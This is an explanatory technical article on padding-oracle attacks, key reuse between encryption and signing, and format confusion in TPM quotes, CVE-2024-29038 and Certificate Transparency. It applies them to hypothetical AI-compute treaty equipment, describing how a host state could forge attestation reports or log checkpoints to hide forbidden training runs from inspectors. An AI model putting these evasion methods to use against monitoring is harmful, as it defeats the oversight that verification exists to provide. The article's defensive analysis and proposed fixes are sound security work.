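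A server that sends identical replies may still take different amounts of time to send them. *Everlasting ROBOT* (Kario, 2023) measured a difference of just under 30 nanoseconds in OpenSSL, whose replies took about 381 microseconds, and attributed it to code that stores numbers with leading zeros in less space. Kario also attacked two Python libraries using 1024-bit keys, decrypting a message in about nine hours with one and four with the other. The proposed remedy is to compute the fake message from the ciphertext and the private key instead of choosing it at random, so that the same bad ciphertext always gives the same fake. This would also have defeated the repeated connection in DROWN.

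Red Hat's *The Marvin Attack*, a page about Kario's results, lists several dozen affected products, with security notices as recent as 2025, and notes that the attack also applies to smart cards and hardware security modules. Putting a key inside tamper-resistant hardware does not help if the hardware responds to the attacker's queries. The page also warns site owners that turning off RSA key exchange on their website is not enough if a mail server uses the same key.

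DROWN's combination of an old protocol version and a shared key also appeared in virtual private networks. Companies connect their offices with a protocol called IKE, whose second version replaced the first in 2005. Felsch, Grothe and colleagues (2018), in *The Dangers of Key Reuse*, found padding oracles in the first version on equipment from Cisco, Huawei, Clavister and ZyXEL. They used these oracles to forge signatures with the shared key and so attack the second version too. The attack must finish before the connection setup times out, which on Cisco equipment takes 60 seconds for the old version and 240 for the new one. The Clavister and ZyXEL devices processed messages sent to the vulnerable mode even though it was undocumented and had no setting.

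ZyXEL did not fix the model that Felsch and colleagues tested because the company no longer supported it. Cisco likewise told Böck and colleagues that it would not fix its ACE load balancers, which it had stopped selling and supporting in 2013. Those devices support only RSA key exchange, which is the vulnerable part, so their owners could not turn it off. The scan still found 521 sites that appeared to use them.

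In July 2026 the internet's standards body prohibited RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2, in a document by Aviram, the first author of the DROWN paper. *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2* argues that TLS 1.2 has no convenient way to tie a key to one use, so a single vulnerable machine endangers every machine that shares its key. A month earlier, Scott Helme (2026) had surveyed the top million websites and found only 106 that still used TLS 1.0, and hardly any that preferred an encryption method without forward secrecy, the property that protects recorded traffic if the server's key leaks later. Popular websites are a poor guide to mail servers, office routers and other equipment that people install once and then leave alone, which would probably include inspection devices in a foreign data centre.

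### Old inspection equipment under a treaty

The taps in the running example send only signed hashes, so an attacker has nothing to decrypt. A treaty might also need a channel for encrypted evidence, such as reports from tamper sensors around the taps or from an employee of the host state who knows of a hidden cluster. The case below adds such a channel and is based on DROWN, not on a published treaty design.

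Suppose the inspecting state has installed terminals at several data centres to receive this evidence. The oldest terminals use the same padding as SSLv2, apply the standard countermeasure, and immediately acknowledge each report with a message encrypted under a 40-bit session key. The short key could be a compromise from the negotiations. A host worried about what the terminals were sending out might have insisted on encryption it could break in an emergency, much as governments once insisted on export ciphers. Later terminals use long session keys and acknowledge a report only after the sender has proved its identity. Both generations hold the same private key so that sensors and informants need only one public key.

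The host can easily record encrypted reports sent to a new terminal because they cross its own network. It then carries out DROWN by sending altered copies to an old terminal at another site. It needs no password, since anyone with the public key can encrypt a report. It never touches the new terminal, so attestation would again not detect the attack.

A criminal with a limited budget must accept whichever message happens to work, but a state could afford to decrypt one particular report, such as the only one an informant ever sent. The attack must then start from one particular number, as it must when forging a signature. Aviram and colleagues estimated that this takes about 34 million queries and, at 2016 prices, $9.5 million of rented computing. After reading the report, the host could identify the informant or move the cluster before an inspection.

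The host's main difficulty is the number of queries. If an old terminal receives one report a minute, the 40,000 connections needed for the smaller attack equal 28 days of normal traffic. Spread over two years, they would add less than 4% to its traffic, which an inspector might put down to faulty sensors. Tens of millions of connections would be obvious to anyone who read the terminal's log. The host would do better with a busy terminal, or with one whose log nobody checks anymore.

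The inspecting state could exploit the same mistake. Suppose the two states generated a key inside the inspecting state's computer in the sealed environment, without either learning it, and the host encrypted the data it supplies after a challenge so that this key could decrypt it. If the inspecting state could record the encrypted data and still ran an older model of the computer with the same key in one of its laboratories, it could use that older computer to read the host's code or model weights.

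Old equipment would probably stay in service longer under a treaty than on the internet. Facebook could patch its servers in a week because it owned them. Replacing a terminal in a foreign data centre requires a visit, and changing its software requires the consent of both states. A host that had found the flaw could welcome the new terminals but object to removing the old ones, citing cost or its own unfinished security review of the replacements.

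If each generation of terminals had its own key, an old terminal could not decrypt reports sent to the new ones. Any reports to the old terminals that the host had recorded would stay exposed until the inspecting state destroyed the old key in every device that held it.

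## Using one key pair for both decryption and signing

The DROWN attack used a server's decryptions to read messages. With RSA, the same decryptions can also produce signatures, so a device that uses one key pair for both decryption and signing can end up signing documents that nobody asked it to sign.

### Why decryption can produce a signature

The holder of an RSA key decrypts a ciphertext c by computing cᵈ mod N. To sign a message, the holder hashes it to a number h and does the same calculation on h, computing hᵈ mod N. Anyone can check a signature s by computing sᵉ mod N and comparing the result with h.

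Suppose a device has a tiny key with N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and a false log checkpoint has the hash 5. The attacker sends 5 to the device as if it were an encrypted message. The device computes 5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 33, and returns 14 as the decrypted text. That number is also a valid signature on the false checkpoint, because 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33.

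Refusing to decrypt the number 5 would not help much. The attacker can multiply 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33, and ask the device to decrypt 7 instead. The device returns 28, and half of that is 14. Cryptographers call this blinding.

Padding stops this simple version of the attack. In the padding standard that TLS used, a block for encryption starts with the bytes 00 02, and a block for signing starts with 00 01, followed by a run of FF bytes and the hash. If an attacker submits a signing block as a ciphertext, the decrypted number looks random and almost never has valid encryption padding, so the device returns an error. But an attacker who can learn only whether the padding was valid can use Bleichenbacher's attack to find cᵈ mod N for any c, including a block the attacker wants signed.

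Suppose the device with the tiny key now reveals only whether the decrypted number lies between 8 and 15. The attacker sends 5 and then two disguised versions of it, 5 × 3³ and 5 × 5³, which leave remainders of 3 and 31 when divided by the key's modulus. The disguises multiply the hidden number by 3 and by 5.

| Attacker sends | Hidden result | Device's answer | Signatures still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
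| 5 | 14 | yes | 8 to 15 |
| 3 | 9 | yes | 14 or 15 |
| 31 | 4 | no | 14 |

Of the numbers from 8 to 15, only 14 and 15 still give a remainder in that range when multiplied by 3. If the signature were 15, multiplying it by 5 would give 75, which leaves a remainder of 9, and the last answer would have been yes. It was no, so the attacker knows the signature is 14 without having seen any decrypted number.

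### The attack on payment cards

Degabriele, Lehmann and colleagues (2011), in *On the Joint Security of Encryption and Signature in EMV*, found that payment cards could leak information in this way. EMV, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, is the standard for chip cards, and more than 1.34 billion of them were in use by late 2011. The standard let a card use one RSA key pair both to sign transactions and to decrypt the PIN, which a shop's terminal can send to the card in encrypted form. Before encrypting the PIN, the terminal puts it into a block with this layout:

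7F | PIN (8 bytes) | the card's challenge (8 bytes) | random padding

After decrypting, the card checks that the first byte is 7F, that the challenge is the one it just issued, and that the PIN is correct. If it checks the first byte before anything else, and an outsider can tell from its timing or power use whether that check succeeded, the card is a partial decryption oracle. It reveals only whether the decrypted number starts with 7F, but that places the number in a known range, as the answers did in the example above.

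Degabriele and colleagues describe how someone with a stolen card could exploit this using a wedge, a device that sits between the card and the terminal and can alter their messages:

1. The wedge lets the card prove to the terminal that it is genuine, as in any purchase.
2. The thief types any PIN. The wedge keeps it from the card and tells the terminal that the PIN was correct.
3. The terminal asks the card to authorise the payment with a transaction certificate and a signature. The certificate is a code that the card computes with a secret it shares with the bank.
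4. The wedge makes up a certificate, writes the message that the card should sign, and blinds it until the card accepts its first byte. It then sends altered versions to the card as encrypted PINs and works out the signature from the card's reactions.
5. The wedge sends the certificate and signature to the terminal, which approves the payment.

The attack works only with cards that sign their transactions, and only when the terminal approves the payment without contacting the bank. An offline terminal does not have the bank's secret, so it relies on the signature and cannot tell that the certificate is invented. A 2010 wedge attack made the terminal accept a PIN while the card recorded that the customer had signed on paper. A terminal can stop that attack by checking the card's record, but not the newer one, because the wedge can write the record itself.

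Forging one signature takes about 2,000 queries with a 1024-bit key, while Bleichenbacher needed about a million to decrypt a message. The difference comes mainly from the padding, since a random number starts with 7F roughly once in 128 to 256 tries, and the two bytes that TLS servers check are 256 times rarer. After the first match, Bleichenbacher's method takes about two queries to halve the range, so narrowing the remaining 1,016 bits takes about 2,000 queries.

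The card's limit on wrong PINs does not stop the attack, because the card never compares these PINs with the stored one. Some cards also count failed decryptions, but one EMV specification gives that counter two bytes, enough for 65,535 failures. Degabriele and colleagues did not try the attack on real cards. They point out that the terminal might time out before the attack finishes, and that the attacker might not be able to observe the check on the first byte. A card that checked the challenge before the first byte would be safe from this attack, since a random block almost never contains the right eight bytes.

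### A signature made with Facebook's key

Böck and colleagues showed in December 2017 that signing through a padding oracle also works on live servers. They signed a message with the private key of facebook.com's HTTPS certificate and sent it to Facebook as proof. The flaw, they explain, came from a change Facebook had made to its copy of OpenSSL. They also made signatures through servers running products from the network equipment company F5.

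Böck and colleagues created the signature by building a normal signing block and running Bleichenbacher's algorithm on it as if it were an intercepted ciphertext. This takes longer than decrypting a real message, which is already known to have valid padding, because the signing block must first be blinded until the server accepts it. They consider this practical only if the server accepts any block that starts with 00 02, without also checking where the message begins. Their program used the original 1998 algorithm and sent its queries one after another over the internet. According to Packet Storm, Kario's later timing attack can also produce signatures.

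The time needed to obtain such signatures limits what an attacker can do with them. The attack usually takes tens of thousands of connections, while a browser expects the server to sign during the TLS handshake, which an attacker can delay by a few seconds at most. But some signatures stay useful for much longer. In early versions of QUIC, a protocol Google developed to load websites faster, a server could use its RSA key once to sign a second, long-lived key and then use only the second key. An attacker who obtained one such signature could impersonate the server without any further use of the RSA key. Google changed the protocol after DROWN.

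A log checkpoint is also long-lived. Suppose, extending the previous section's treaty example, that the terminals for encrypted reports share an RSA key with the taps, and that each tap signs one checkpoint a month. The host could write next month's false log in advance, compute its checkpoint, and then spend a month sending malformed reports to a terminal to obtain the signature. If the terminal revealed the result of a check on a single byte, as the payment card might, the attack would take about 4,000 queries for a 2048-bit key, adding about 9% to the month's traffic at a terminal that normally receives one report a minute. If the terminal revealed only whether both padding bytes were correct, the attack would take far more queries. A million queries at one a minute would take almost two years.

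### Joint security

Sharing a key can still be attractive. Haber and Pinkas, in *Securely Combining Public-Key Cryptosystems* (2001), consider a large system in which every user already has a signing key and a user later needs to send encrypted messages. Separate encryption keys would require new certificates and changes throughout the system. Two states that had spent months agreeing on how to register each tap's public key might have the same reason to reuse it for an encrypted channel.

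Whether one key pair can safely be used for both decryption and signing depends on the joint security of the encryption and signature schemes. Paterson, Schuldt and colleagues, in *On the Joint Security of Encryption and Signature, Revisited* (2011), define this property with two games. In the forgery game, the attacker receives the public key and may request signatures on any messages and decryptions of any ciphertexts. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message they never submitted for signing.

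In the secrecy game, the attacker can make the same requests and chooses two messages of equal length. The challenger encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker must identify which one without requesting the decryption of that ciphertext. A pair of schemes is jointly secure if no realistic attacker can win the forgery game or do noticeably better than guessing in the secrecy game. An attacker can win the forgery game against unpadded RSA with one request, as the example with N = 33 shows.

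Paterson and colleagues also construct two schemes that are secure alone but completely insecure when they share a key pair. They start with any secure signature scheme and any secure encryption scheme, and treat the two private keys as parts of one larger key. They then change signing to attach the decryption key to every signature, and decryption to return the signing key whenever a ciphertext is malformed. Using only one of the schemes is safe, because the decryption key doesn't help anyone forge signatures and the signing key doesn't help anyone decrypt. But a device that uses both reveals its decryption key with its first signature, and anyone can get its signing key by sending it a malformed ciphertext.

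They call this example pathological, and no engineer would build such a device. The payment card attack is less extreme but more worrying in practice, because it exploits a design that engineers chose to reduce cost and storage.

### How a proof of joint security works

Haber and Pinkas showed that many pairs of schemes can share key material. An ordinary security proof for one scheme does not account for an attacker who can also use a second scheme with the same key. They addressed this by building a simulator that answers requests to the second scheme without the private key. If the attacker cannot distinguish the simulator's answers from real ones, access to the second scheme does not help the attacker break the first, because the attacker could have run the simulator instead.

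Schnorr signatures, for example, can be simulated without the signing key. The private key is a number x, and the public key is y = gˣ, in a group where nobody can feasibly compute x from y. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number k, computes R = gᵏ, hashes R and m together to get t = H(R, m), and computes s = k + tx. The signature consists of R and s, and it is valid if gˢ = R × yᵗ. The simulator instead picks s and t at random first, then computes R = gˢ / yᵗ and declares that H(R, m) is t. The equation then holds, although the simulator never used x.

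An attacker cannot do this in reality, because nobody can choose what a real hash function returns. The proof replaces the hash function with an imaginary source of random answers that every party has to consult and that the simulator controls. This is called the random-oracle model. It is a widely accepted idealisation, but a real hash function is a fixed program that anyone can run, so proofs that use the model are weaker than proofs in the standard model, which does without it. The method also fails if the decryption procedure calls the same hash function on the same inputs, since the simulator might then have to give two different answers for the same input. The proof therefore has to keep the inputs separate.

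In the random-oracle model, Haber and Pinkas's results cover Schnorr signatures, a hashed version of ElGamal signatures, and RSA signatures with PSS padding. For encryption, they cover OAEP+, a relative of the OAEP padding that TLS did not adopt. So, at least in that model, even RSA can use one key for both decryption and signing if both paddings are right. Haber and Pinkas also have results in the standard model, for example for schemes by Cramer and Shoup, whose signatures depend on a variant of the RSA assumption. None of their proofs requires assumptions beyond those the separate schemes need. But according to Paterson and colleagues, the two schemes' key pairs in the standard-model examples can only overlap, not be identical.

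### Pairs that can share a key

The organisation that runs the EMV standard was considering elliptic-curve algorithms as the likely replacement for its RSA design, with ECIES to encrypt the PIN and either EC-Schnorr or EC-DSA to sign transactions. Degabriele and colleagues, who also attacked the RSA design, proved both combinations jointly secure, under different conditions.

The proof for ECIES with EC-Schnorr uses the random-oracle model and two assumptions. The first, the gap Diffie–Hellman assumption, is that an attacker who sees gᵃ and gᵇ cannot compute gᵃᵇ, even with a helper that recognises the right answer. ECIES needs this assumption anyway. The second is that the attacker cannot compute x from gˣ, even with the same helper. The proof for EC-Schnorr alone assumes this only for attackers without the helper. The second assumption follows from the first, so sharing the key adds no assumptions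 to the system as a whole, but the signatures depend on a stronger assumption than they would with their own key.

For ECIES with EC-DSA, the proof uses the generic group model, in which attackers can use only the basic operations of the elliptic curve and cannot exploit how a computer represents the curve's points. The proof also requires several properties of the hash function and of the step in EC-DSA that turns a point into a number. Earlier proofs for each scheme separately needed almost the same conditions.

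In *Joint security of encryption and signature in RuCMS*, Babueva, Bozhko and Kyazhin (2025) of the Moscow company CryptoPro studied a Russian format for signed and encrypted messages. They proved that its method of delivering an encryption key stays secure when the attacker can also get signatures, and that its signatures, a generalised form of ElGamal, stay unforgeable when the attacker can also use the decryption side. The secrecy result uses a slightly weaker security definition, in which the attacker may not ask about ciphertexts that are recognisably equivalent to the challenge. They conclude that using one key opens no fundamentally new class of attacks, though their subtitle begins "two keys are better".

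Software developers have been similarly cautious. The libsodium library can convert a signing key for the popular Ed25519 scheme into an encryption key. Its documentation cites a paper on using one key pair for this combination of signing and encryption, but still strongly recommends separate keys where practical. *Using Ed25519 signing keys for encryption*, a developer's account of building an encryption tool that accepts existing login keys, calls the same reuse dangerous for RSA keys.

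### Schemes designed to share a key

Paterson and colleagues wanted one key pair for both uses whose security did not depend on idealised hash functions. They started from identity-based encryption, in which any string, such as an e-mail address, can serve as a public key, and the holder of a master key computes the matching private key. One known technique turns this into a signature scheme in which the signature on a message is the private key for that message. Another turns it into ordinary encryption, in which each sender encrypts to a fresh string and the recipient computes the private key for it.

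Using these two techniques under one master key would be insecure without a safeguard, because an attacker who intercepted an encrypted message could request a signature on the string its sender had used and receive the key that decrypts the message. Paterson and colleagues prevent this by prefixing every string with one bit, which has one value for signatures and the other for encryption. The combination is then jointly secure under fairly weak requirements on the identity-based scheme.

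They compare such designs with giving a device two separate keys, which is always jointly secure if each scheme is secure alone. A shared key is therefore only worth using if it is smaller or faster than two separate ones. Their most efficient design has a public key of 1,280 bits and signatures of 768 bits at the 128-bit security level, and its security depends on assumptions about pairings, a special operation on elliptic curves. The savings matter most for smart cards and other small devices, and less for a tap in a data centre, which has plenty of room for a second key.

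Bellare, Meiklejohn and Thomson, in *Key-Versatile Signatures and Applications* (2014), proved more generally that signatures can be added to any encryption scheme that is secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks. The public key doesn't change, so nobody needs a new certificate. Each signature is a zero-knowledge proof, tied to the message, that the signer knows the private key. It reveals nothing else about that key, so it doesn't weaken the encryption. Anyone who could forge a signature would have to know the private key, and could therefore break the encryption too.

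The construction assumes that nobody can compute the private key from the public one, which any secure encryption scheme guarantees, and that a strong type of zero-knowledge proof exists. Bellare and colleagues warn that the result is theoretical and the construction is inefficient. The proof system also requires public parameters, and the security argument relies on parameters generated with a hidden trapdoor looking the same as honest ones. Whoever has the trapdoor can forge signatures and extract the private key from genuine ones. Two states that distrust each other would have to generate the parameters jointly, because if one generated them alone, the other could not check whether it had kept a trapdoor.

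Post-quantum cryptography, which aims to withstand future quantum computers, does not yet have a comparable set of results. The main American standards are ML-KEM for delivering encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures. They use different moduli, 3,329 and 8,380,417, so they cannot use the same key pair directly. A device could generate both private keys from one stored secret, but no published proof appears to cover the two schemes when they share key material. The nearest recent work, *Compact, Efficient and Non-Separable Hybrid Signatures* (Devevey, Guerreau and Roméas, 2025), combines an older signature scheme with a post-quantum one and defines a security notion that includes cross-protocol attacks, but it does not cover decryption.

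### What a proof would cover in a treaty device

A treaty designer could rely on these results only for the exact pair of schemes in a proof, and only if the device gives an attacker no more access than the proof allows. The second condition is easier to miss. In the forgery game, the attacker submits whole messages and the signer hashes them. But the chip that holds a tap's key may sign hashes computed elsewhere, which the calibration attack described earlier relies on. Such a device would be open to that attack even if the schemes were jointly secure.

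Errors cause a similar mismatch, because every failed decryption in the security games returns the same failure signal, while Facebook's server also revealed the kind of failure. If a treaty terminal had that flaw, the host might be able to read encrypted reports. The host might also be able to forge the taps' records if the terminal shared a key with them.

Haber and Pinkas mention another problem that a proof of joint security cannot solve. Owners should destroy a signing key when it expires so that nobody can sign with it later, but they often archive decryption keys to read old data. An inspecting state might reasonably keep a copy of a terminal's key to reread old reports. If that key also signed the taps' records, the host could claim that the inspecting state had forged any record that showed a violation, and a third country could not tell from the signature who was right.

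## Signing attestation reports and log records with one key

A host can misuse a device's signing key even if the device never decrypts anything. If the same key signs attestation reports and log records, the host may be able to write a log record that the device will sign and the inspecting state will read as a report. This does not break the signature scheme. In the forgery game described in the previous section, the attacker wins only with a signature on a message they never submitted for signing, and here the host submits the message.

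### A log record that reads as a report

A signature covers a string of bytes, and the meaning of those bytes depends on the format the checker uses to read them. If two formats share a key and a string is valid in both, a signature on that string made for one use is also valid for the other.

The example below uses simpler formats than a real device would. A treaty requires the AI servers in the host's data centre to run an approved monitoring program. Each server has a security chip that holds the device key and measures the program as it loads. The chip signs two kinds of message, both 72 bytes long:

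- An attestation report consists of a 32-byte challenge from the inspecting state, the 32-byte measurement of the program, and the time in 8 bytes. The chip fills in the measurement and the time itself.
- A log record is 72 bytes of free text that the server's software sends to the chip.

The chip hashes every message itself, so the host cannot submit a ready-made hash, as it did in the calibration attack.

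The host loads a different program, which hides forbidden training runs. The chip measures that program, so a genuine report would expose it. When the inspecting state's challenge arrives, the host doesn't request a report. It writes this log record:

| Bytes | Value in hexadecimal | Read as a log record | Read as a report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–32 | 9C 41 E7 … 5B | Text | The inspecting state's challenge |
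| 33–64 | A3 0F 62 … D8 | Text | The measurement of the approved program |
| 65–72 | 00 00 00 00 6B 36 EC 80 | Text | Midnight UTC on 1 January 2027, in seconds since 1970 |

The chip signs the record, and the host sends the 72 bytes and the signature to the inspecting state as a report. The inspecting state's software finds a valid signature, the challenge it has just sent, a measurement on the approved list and the current time, so it accepts the report. The host can get the approved measurement by measuring the approved program itself. The challenge stops the host from resending an old report, but it doesn't stop this attack, because the host receives the challenge before writing the record. The attack takes one signature and almost no computing, and the host can repeat it for every challenge.

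A chip that accepted only printable characters in log records would happen to block this attack if challenges, hashes and times were sent as raw bytes. A random byte has a 95 in 256 chance of being printable, so a random 32-byte challenge is entirely printable about once in 60 trillion tries, and the zero bytes in the time are never printable. But engineers often send challenges and hashes as hexadecimal digits and times as decimal digits, which are all printable, so the restriction would not stop the attack.

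The forged report may leave a trace, since the log should contain a record that begins with the inspecting state's challenge. An inspector who searched the log for past challenges would find it. However, a signature on a record does not show that the record reached the log, and a host that can drop records after the chip signs them can drop this one too.

### A report that reads as a log checkpoint

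The reverse attack works even on a device that runs exactly the agreed software. Suppose the tap in the running example signs both reports and log checkpoints, and a checkpoint is also 72 bytes long. The checkpoint contains the 32-byte root of the log, the 32-byte measurement of the software that keeps the log, and the time. Including the measurement is sensible because it shows which software version produced the checkpoint.

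The host runs a forbidden workload and builds a false log, as in the calibration attack. It then asks the tap for an attestation report and sends the root of the false log as the challenge. Roots and challenges are both 32 bytes with no visible pattern, so the tap cannot detect the substitution. The report contains the false root, the tap's correct measurement and the correct time, which together form a valid checkpoint for the false log. The host delivers this checkpoint and withholds the real one.

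The two states could prevent this by having the tap answer only requests signed by the inspecting state. But then the inspecting state could use the same trick to frame the host. It could invent a log full of forbidden traffic, send that log's root as a challenge and receive a checkpoint that contradicts the real one, making it look as if the host had kept two versions of its log. The host could save every challenge and later show that the supposed checkpoint was a reply to one of them, but a third country would have to trust the host's copy.

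### How the Trusted Platform Module marks its own statements

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip from the first section, has to solve the same problem because one of its keys can sign several kinds of statement as well as outside data. The specification for these chips, the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), allows a TPM to sign statements about the software measurements in its registers, its clock, its record of past commands and the other keys it holds.

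Each of these statements begins with the reserved value 0xFF544347. Debian's *tpm.py*, which reads such statements, also writes this value as the byte FF followed by the letters TCG. The rest of the statement contains, in order, a code for its type, the name of the signing key, data from the requester (no longer than a hash), the clock reading, the firmware version and the content.

The reserved value would not help if the host could get the same key to sign outside data that began with it. The TPM therefore has restricted keys, which sign outside data only through this procedure:

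1. The computer sends the data to the TPM, and the TPM computes the hash.
2. The TPM checks the first four bytes of the data. If they differ from the reserved value, it returns the hash with a ticket, a short code that only the same TPM can produce.
3. The computer sends the hash and the ticket back and requests a signature.
4. The TPM checks the ticket and signs. Without a valid ticket, a restricted key does not sign a hash from outside.

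The ticket is necessary because the signing step handles only the hash, which does not show how the data began. If a device checked the first four bytes in ordinary software and then passed a hash to the chip, the host could skip that check, making the calibration attack possible again.

With a restricted key, the forged log record in the example would fail. If the host started the record with the reserved value, the TPM would not issue a ticket for it, and if the host started it with anything else, the record would not have the format of a report.

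The inspecting state also has to know that the key is restricted. A TPM can also hold unrestricted keys, which sign any hash. The host could write a false statement that includes the reserved value, hash it on another computer and have the TPM sign the hash with an unrestricted key. The Trusted Computing Group therefore places the highest confidence in a restricted key that cannot leave the chip and has a certificate from the manufacturer.

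The rule could also help a host keep records out of a log. Suppose the logging software asks the TPM to sign each hash of network traffic as a separate message. The host varies a forbidden payload until its hash begins with FF 54 43 47. This takes about 4.3 billion attempts, or well under a second on a chip as fast as Bitcoin-mining hardware. The TPM issues no ticket for that hash, so the record gets no signature. If the software skips records it cannot sign, the log will omit the forbidden traffic. Starting every record with a fixed label would prevent this, since no record could then begin with the reserved value.

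### One TPM key for reports and logs

The TPM can also sign something very close to a log checkpoint. Its owner can choose commands to audit, and after each of these the chip updates a running hash:

new value = H(old value, hash of the command, hash of the response)

The computer keeps the full list of commands outside the TPM, where the computer's operator could alter it. To check the list, an auditor gets the TPM to sign the running hash, then checks that the list produces the same hash. A counter increases each time a new list begins, so the auditor can tell if a list is missing. The same restricted key can sign both the running hash and a report on the computer's software, because each signed statement contains a type code that shows which one it is. A checker must compare this type code as well as the reserved value.

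This protection covers only formats that begin with the reserved value. That limit mattered when the Trusted Computing Group added a command for signing certificates. Certificates follow an older standard, X.509, and begin differently, so a restricted key would sign a false certificate from outside the TPM like any other data. The specification warns certificate authorities about this and adds a stricter type of key that can sign only certificates and statements that the TPM itself has put together.

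A treaty system could have the same problem if the two states later added a new kind of message, such as a repair record, to a device that protected only the formats it had at installation.

### CVE-2024-29038: a verifier that did not check the mark

The reserved value is useful only if the software that receives a report checks it. A common tool for verifying quotes, the TPM's signed statements about its registers, is `tpm2 checkquote` from the tpm2-tools package. It did not check the value from version 4.1 until version 5.7, which fixed the flaw. According to the CVE Program's official record, *tpm2 does not detect if quote was not generated by TPM* (2024), an attacker could generate arbitrary quote data without the tool detecting it.

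Even a restricted key would not have prevented the attack. The specification and the fix together imply these steps:

1. The attacker writes a false quote that lists approved software and the checker's fresh challenge, but starts it with four zero bytes in place of the reserved value.
2. The TPM hashes the false quote and issues a ticket, because the data does not begin with the reserved value.
3. The TPM signs the hash with its restricted key.
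4. The tool finds that the signature is valid, reads the remaining fields as a quote and accepts it.

The TPM works as specified throughout. The first four bytes of the signed data are wrong, which shows that the data came from outside the TPM, but the tool ignored those bytes.

Repp (2023) fixed the flaw in *tpm2_checkquote* by adding seven lines that compare the first field with the reserved value and reject the quote if they differ. Ordinary testing could easily miss such an omission, because genuine quotes have the right value and pass with or without the check, and only a deliberately malformed quote would reveal it.

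A related library had the same flaw. Rapid7's *CVE-2024-29040* (2024) describes a function that received the quote as text, converted it back into the TPM's format and accepted any number in the field for the reserved value. A verifier could therefore receive a description that did not match the device's actual, possibly malicious, state.

Repp wrote the fix in October 2023, and the CVE Program published its record of the vulnerability in June 2024. Gatica's *CVE-2024-29038 tpm2-tools* (2024), an entry in Red Hat's bug tracker, shows that Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 received the fix on 12 November 2024, more than a year after Repp wrote it.

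The official severity scores are fairly low. The CVE Program gives the flaw 4.3 out of 10, while Red Hat's *CVE-2024-29038* gives it 4.4 and lists a score of 3.3 from the American National Vulnerability Database. All three scores are lower because the attacker needs local access to the machine. A host state that owns the data centre already has that access, so the scores understate how much the flaw would matter under a treaty.

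The inspecting state could fix such a mistake more easily than it could replace an old terminal at the host's site, since the verifying software runs on the inspecting state's own computers. It could also recheck old reports, because the signature covers the four bytes that the tool ignored, so the host cannot change them afterwards. But this works only if the inspecting state has kept the complete signed data, because the verdicts alone would not show which reports were false.

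### How Certificate Transparency labels two kinds of statement

Certificate Transparency uses a simpler solution. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes public logs of TLS certificates that let anyone audit the authorities issuing them. Each log signs two kinds of statement with one key. A certificate timestamp commits the log to including a particular certificate. A tree head is a checkpoint of the log with the time, the number of entries and the root.

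The signed data begins with a version byte and a type byte. In Debian's *types.go*, which implements the standard, the type is 0 for a certificate timestamp and 1 for a tree head. Outsiders can influence what the log signs by submitting certificates, but the certificate comes after the version, the type and the log's clock reading. A submitter cannot change those earlier bytes, and so cannot get a timestamp that reads as a tree head.

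Even without the type byte, the two statements would be hard to confuse, because the tree head data is only 50 bytes long and a certificate usually takes up hundreds. The type byte saves the designers from repeating this argument every time they change a format.

Verifiers also handle the type byte differently from the TPM's reserved value. The log does not send the byte with the signature. To check a tree head, a program builds the signed data itself from the time, the number of entries and the root, and inserts the value 1. A signature made for a certificate timestamp covers data containing 0, so the check fails. The software therefore needs no separate comparison, which a programmer could forget. The `tpm2 checkquote` tool instead received the complete statement, including the first four bytes, and verified the signature on it as it stood.

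In the 72-byte example, the chip could put the byte 00 before each log record and 01 before each report. The host could still write a record containing the challenge, the approved measurement and the time, and the chip would sign it with 00 in front. The inspecting state would put 01 in front when checking the signature, so the check would fail. The same change would stop the reverse attack if checkpoints began with 02.

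Certificate Transparency also labels the data it hashes in the log's Merkle tree, putting 00 before each entry and 01 before each pair of hashes. Without these labels, someone could present the 64 bytes of two joined hashes as an entry, and a log of four entries would then have the same root as a log of two. The signed tree head includes the number of entries, which would expose the difference, but the 72-byte checkpoint in the example does not, so it would match both logs.

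The type byte protects a key only if every message signed with that key has one. If the chip also signed unlabelled text, the host could get a forged report signed by submitting text that began with 01 and continued as a report. A restricted TPM key is safer in this respect because the chip checks all outside data, whatever program sends it. In Certificate Transparency, the operator must ensure that nobody uses the log's key for anything else. A treaty device could combine the two methods by having the chip add the label itself and offer no other way to use the key.

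### What a host can put into current reports

The most relevant real formats are those of confidential-computing processors and AI accelerators. Confidential computing encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines on a server, cannot read it. Reports from these systems include fields for data that the processor does not interpret:

| Report | Field | Who fills it |
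| --- | --- | --- |
| TPM quote | Up to about one hash of extra data | Whoever requests the quote |
| AMD SEV-SNP | 64 bytes of report data | Software inside the virtual machine |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Host data | The hypervisor, at launch |
| Intel TDX | 64 bytes of report data | Software inside the virtual machine |
| NVIDIA H100 | A nonce | Whoever requests the report |

The 64-byte fields are for linking a report to something else. A comment in Android's copy of the Linux kernel code describes the likely content as a public key and a nonce for a key exchange. The Linux documentation page *configfs-tsm-report* recommends a nonce but notes that the kernel does not restrict the content.

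AMD's format would resist the simple attack from the example. According to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the signature covers 672 bytes, beginning with a version number, so a 72-byte log record could not pass for the whole report. If the hypervisor requests a report, the firmware fills the report data with zeros, as Edgeless Systems explains, so only software inside the virtual machine can put a value there.

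The greater risk arises when a system deliberately uses the free field for log checkpoints. Suppose the approved monitoring program requests a report with the root of its log in the report data, and the inspecting state accepts the report as a signed checkpoint. Any other program with sufficient rights in the same virtual machine could request a report with a different root, and the measurement would not reveal this. In Edgeless Systems' product, for example, the measurement covers the kernel, the first files loaded and the start-up settings, none of which change if an operator logs in later. The host could therefore obtain a false checkpoint with an approved measurement unless the approved software kept its operators out.

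Each AMD report also records which of several privilege levels inside the virtual machine requested it. The monitoring program could run at the most trusted level and the operators' software at a lower one. This would protect the checkpoints only if the inspecting state checked the level in every report, just as `tpm2 checkquote` should have checked the reserved value.

Using the field for two purposes would bring back the original confusion. Edgeless Systems fills it with a hash of a nonce and the public key for an encrypted connection. If a treaty system sometimes put such a hash in the field and sometimes a log root, the inspecting state could not tell from the signed bytes which one it had received.

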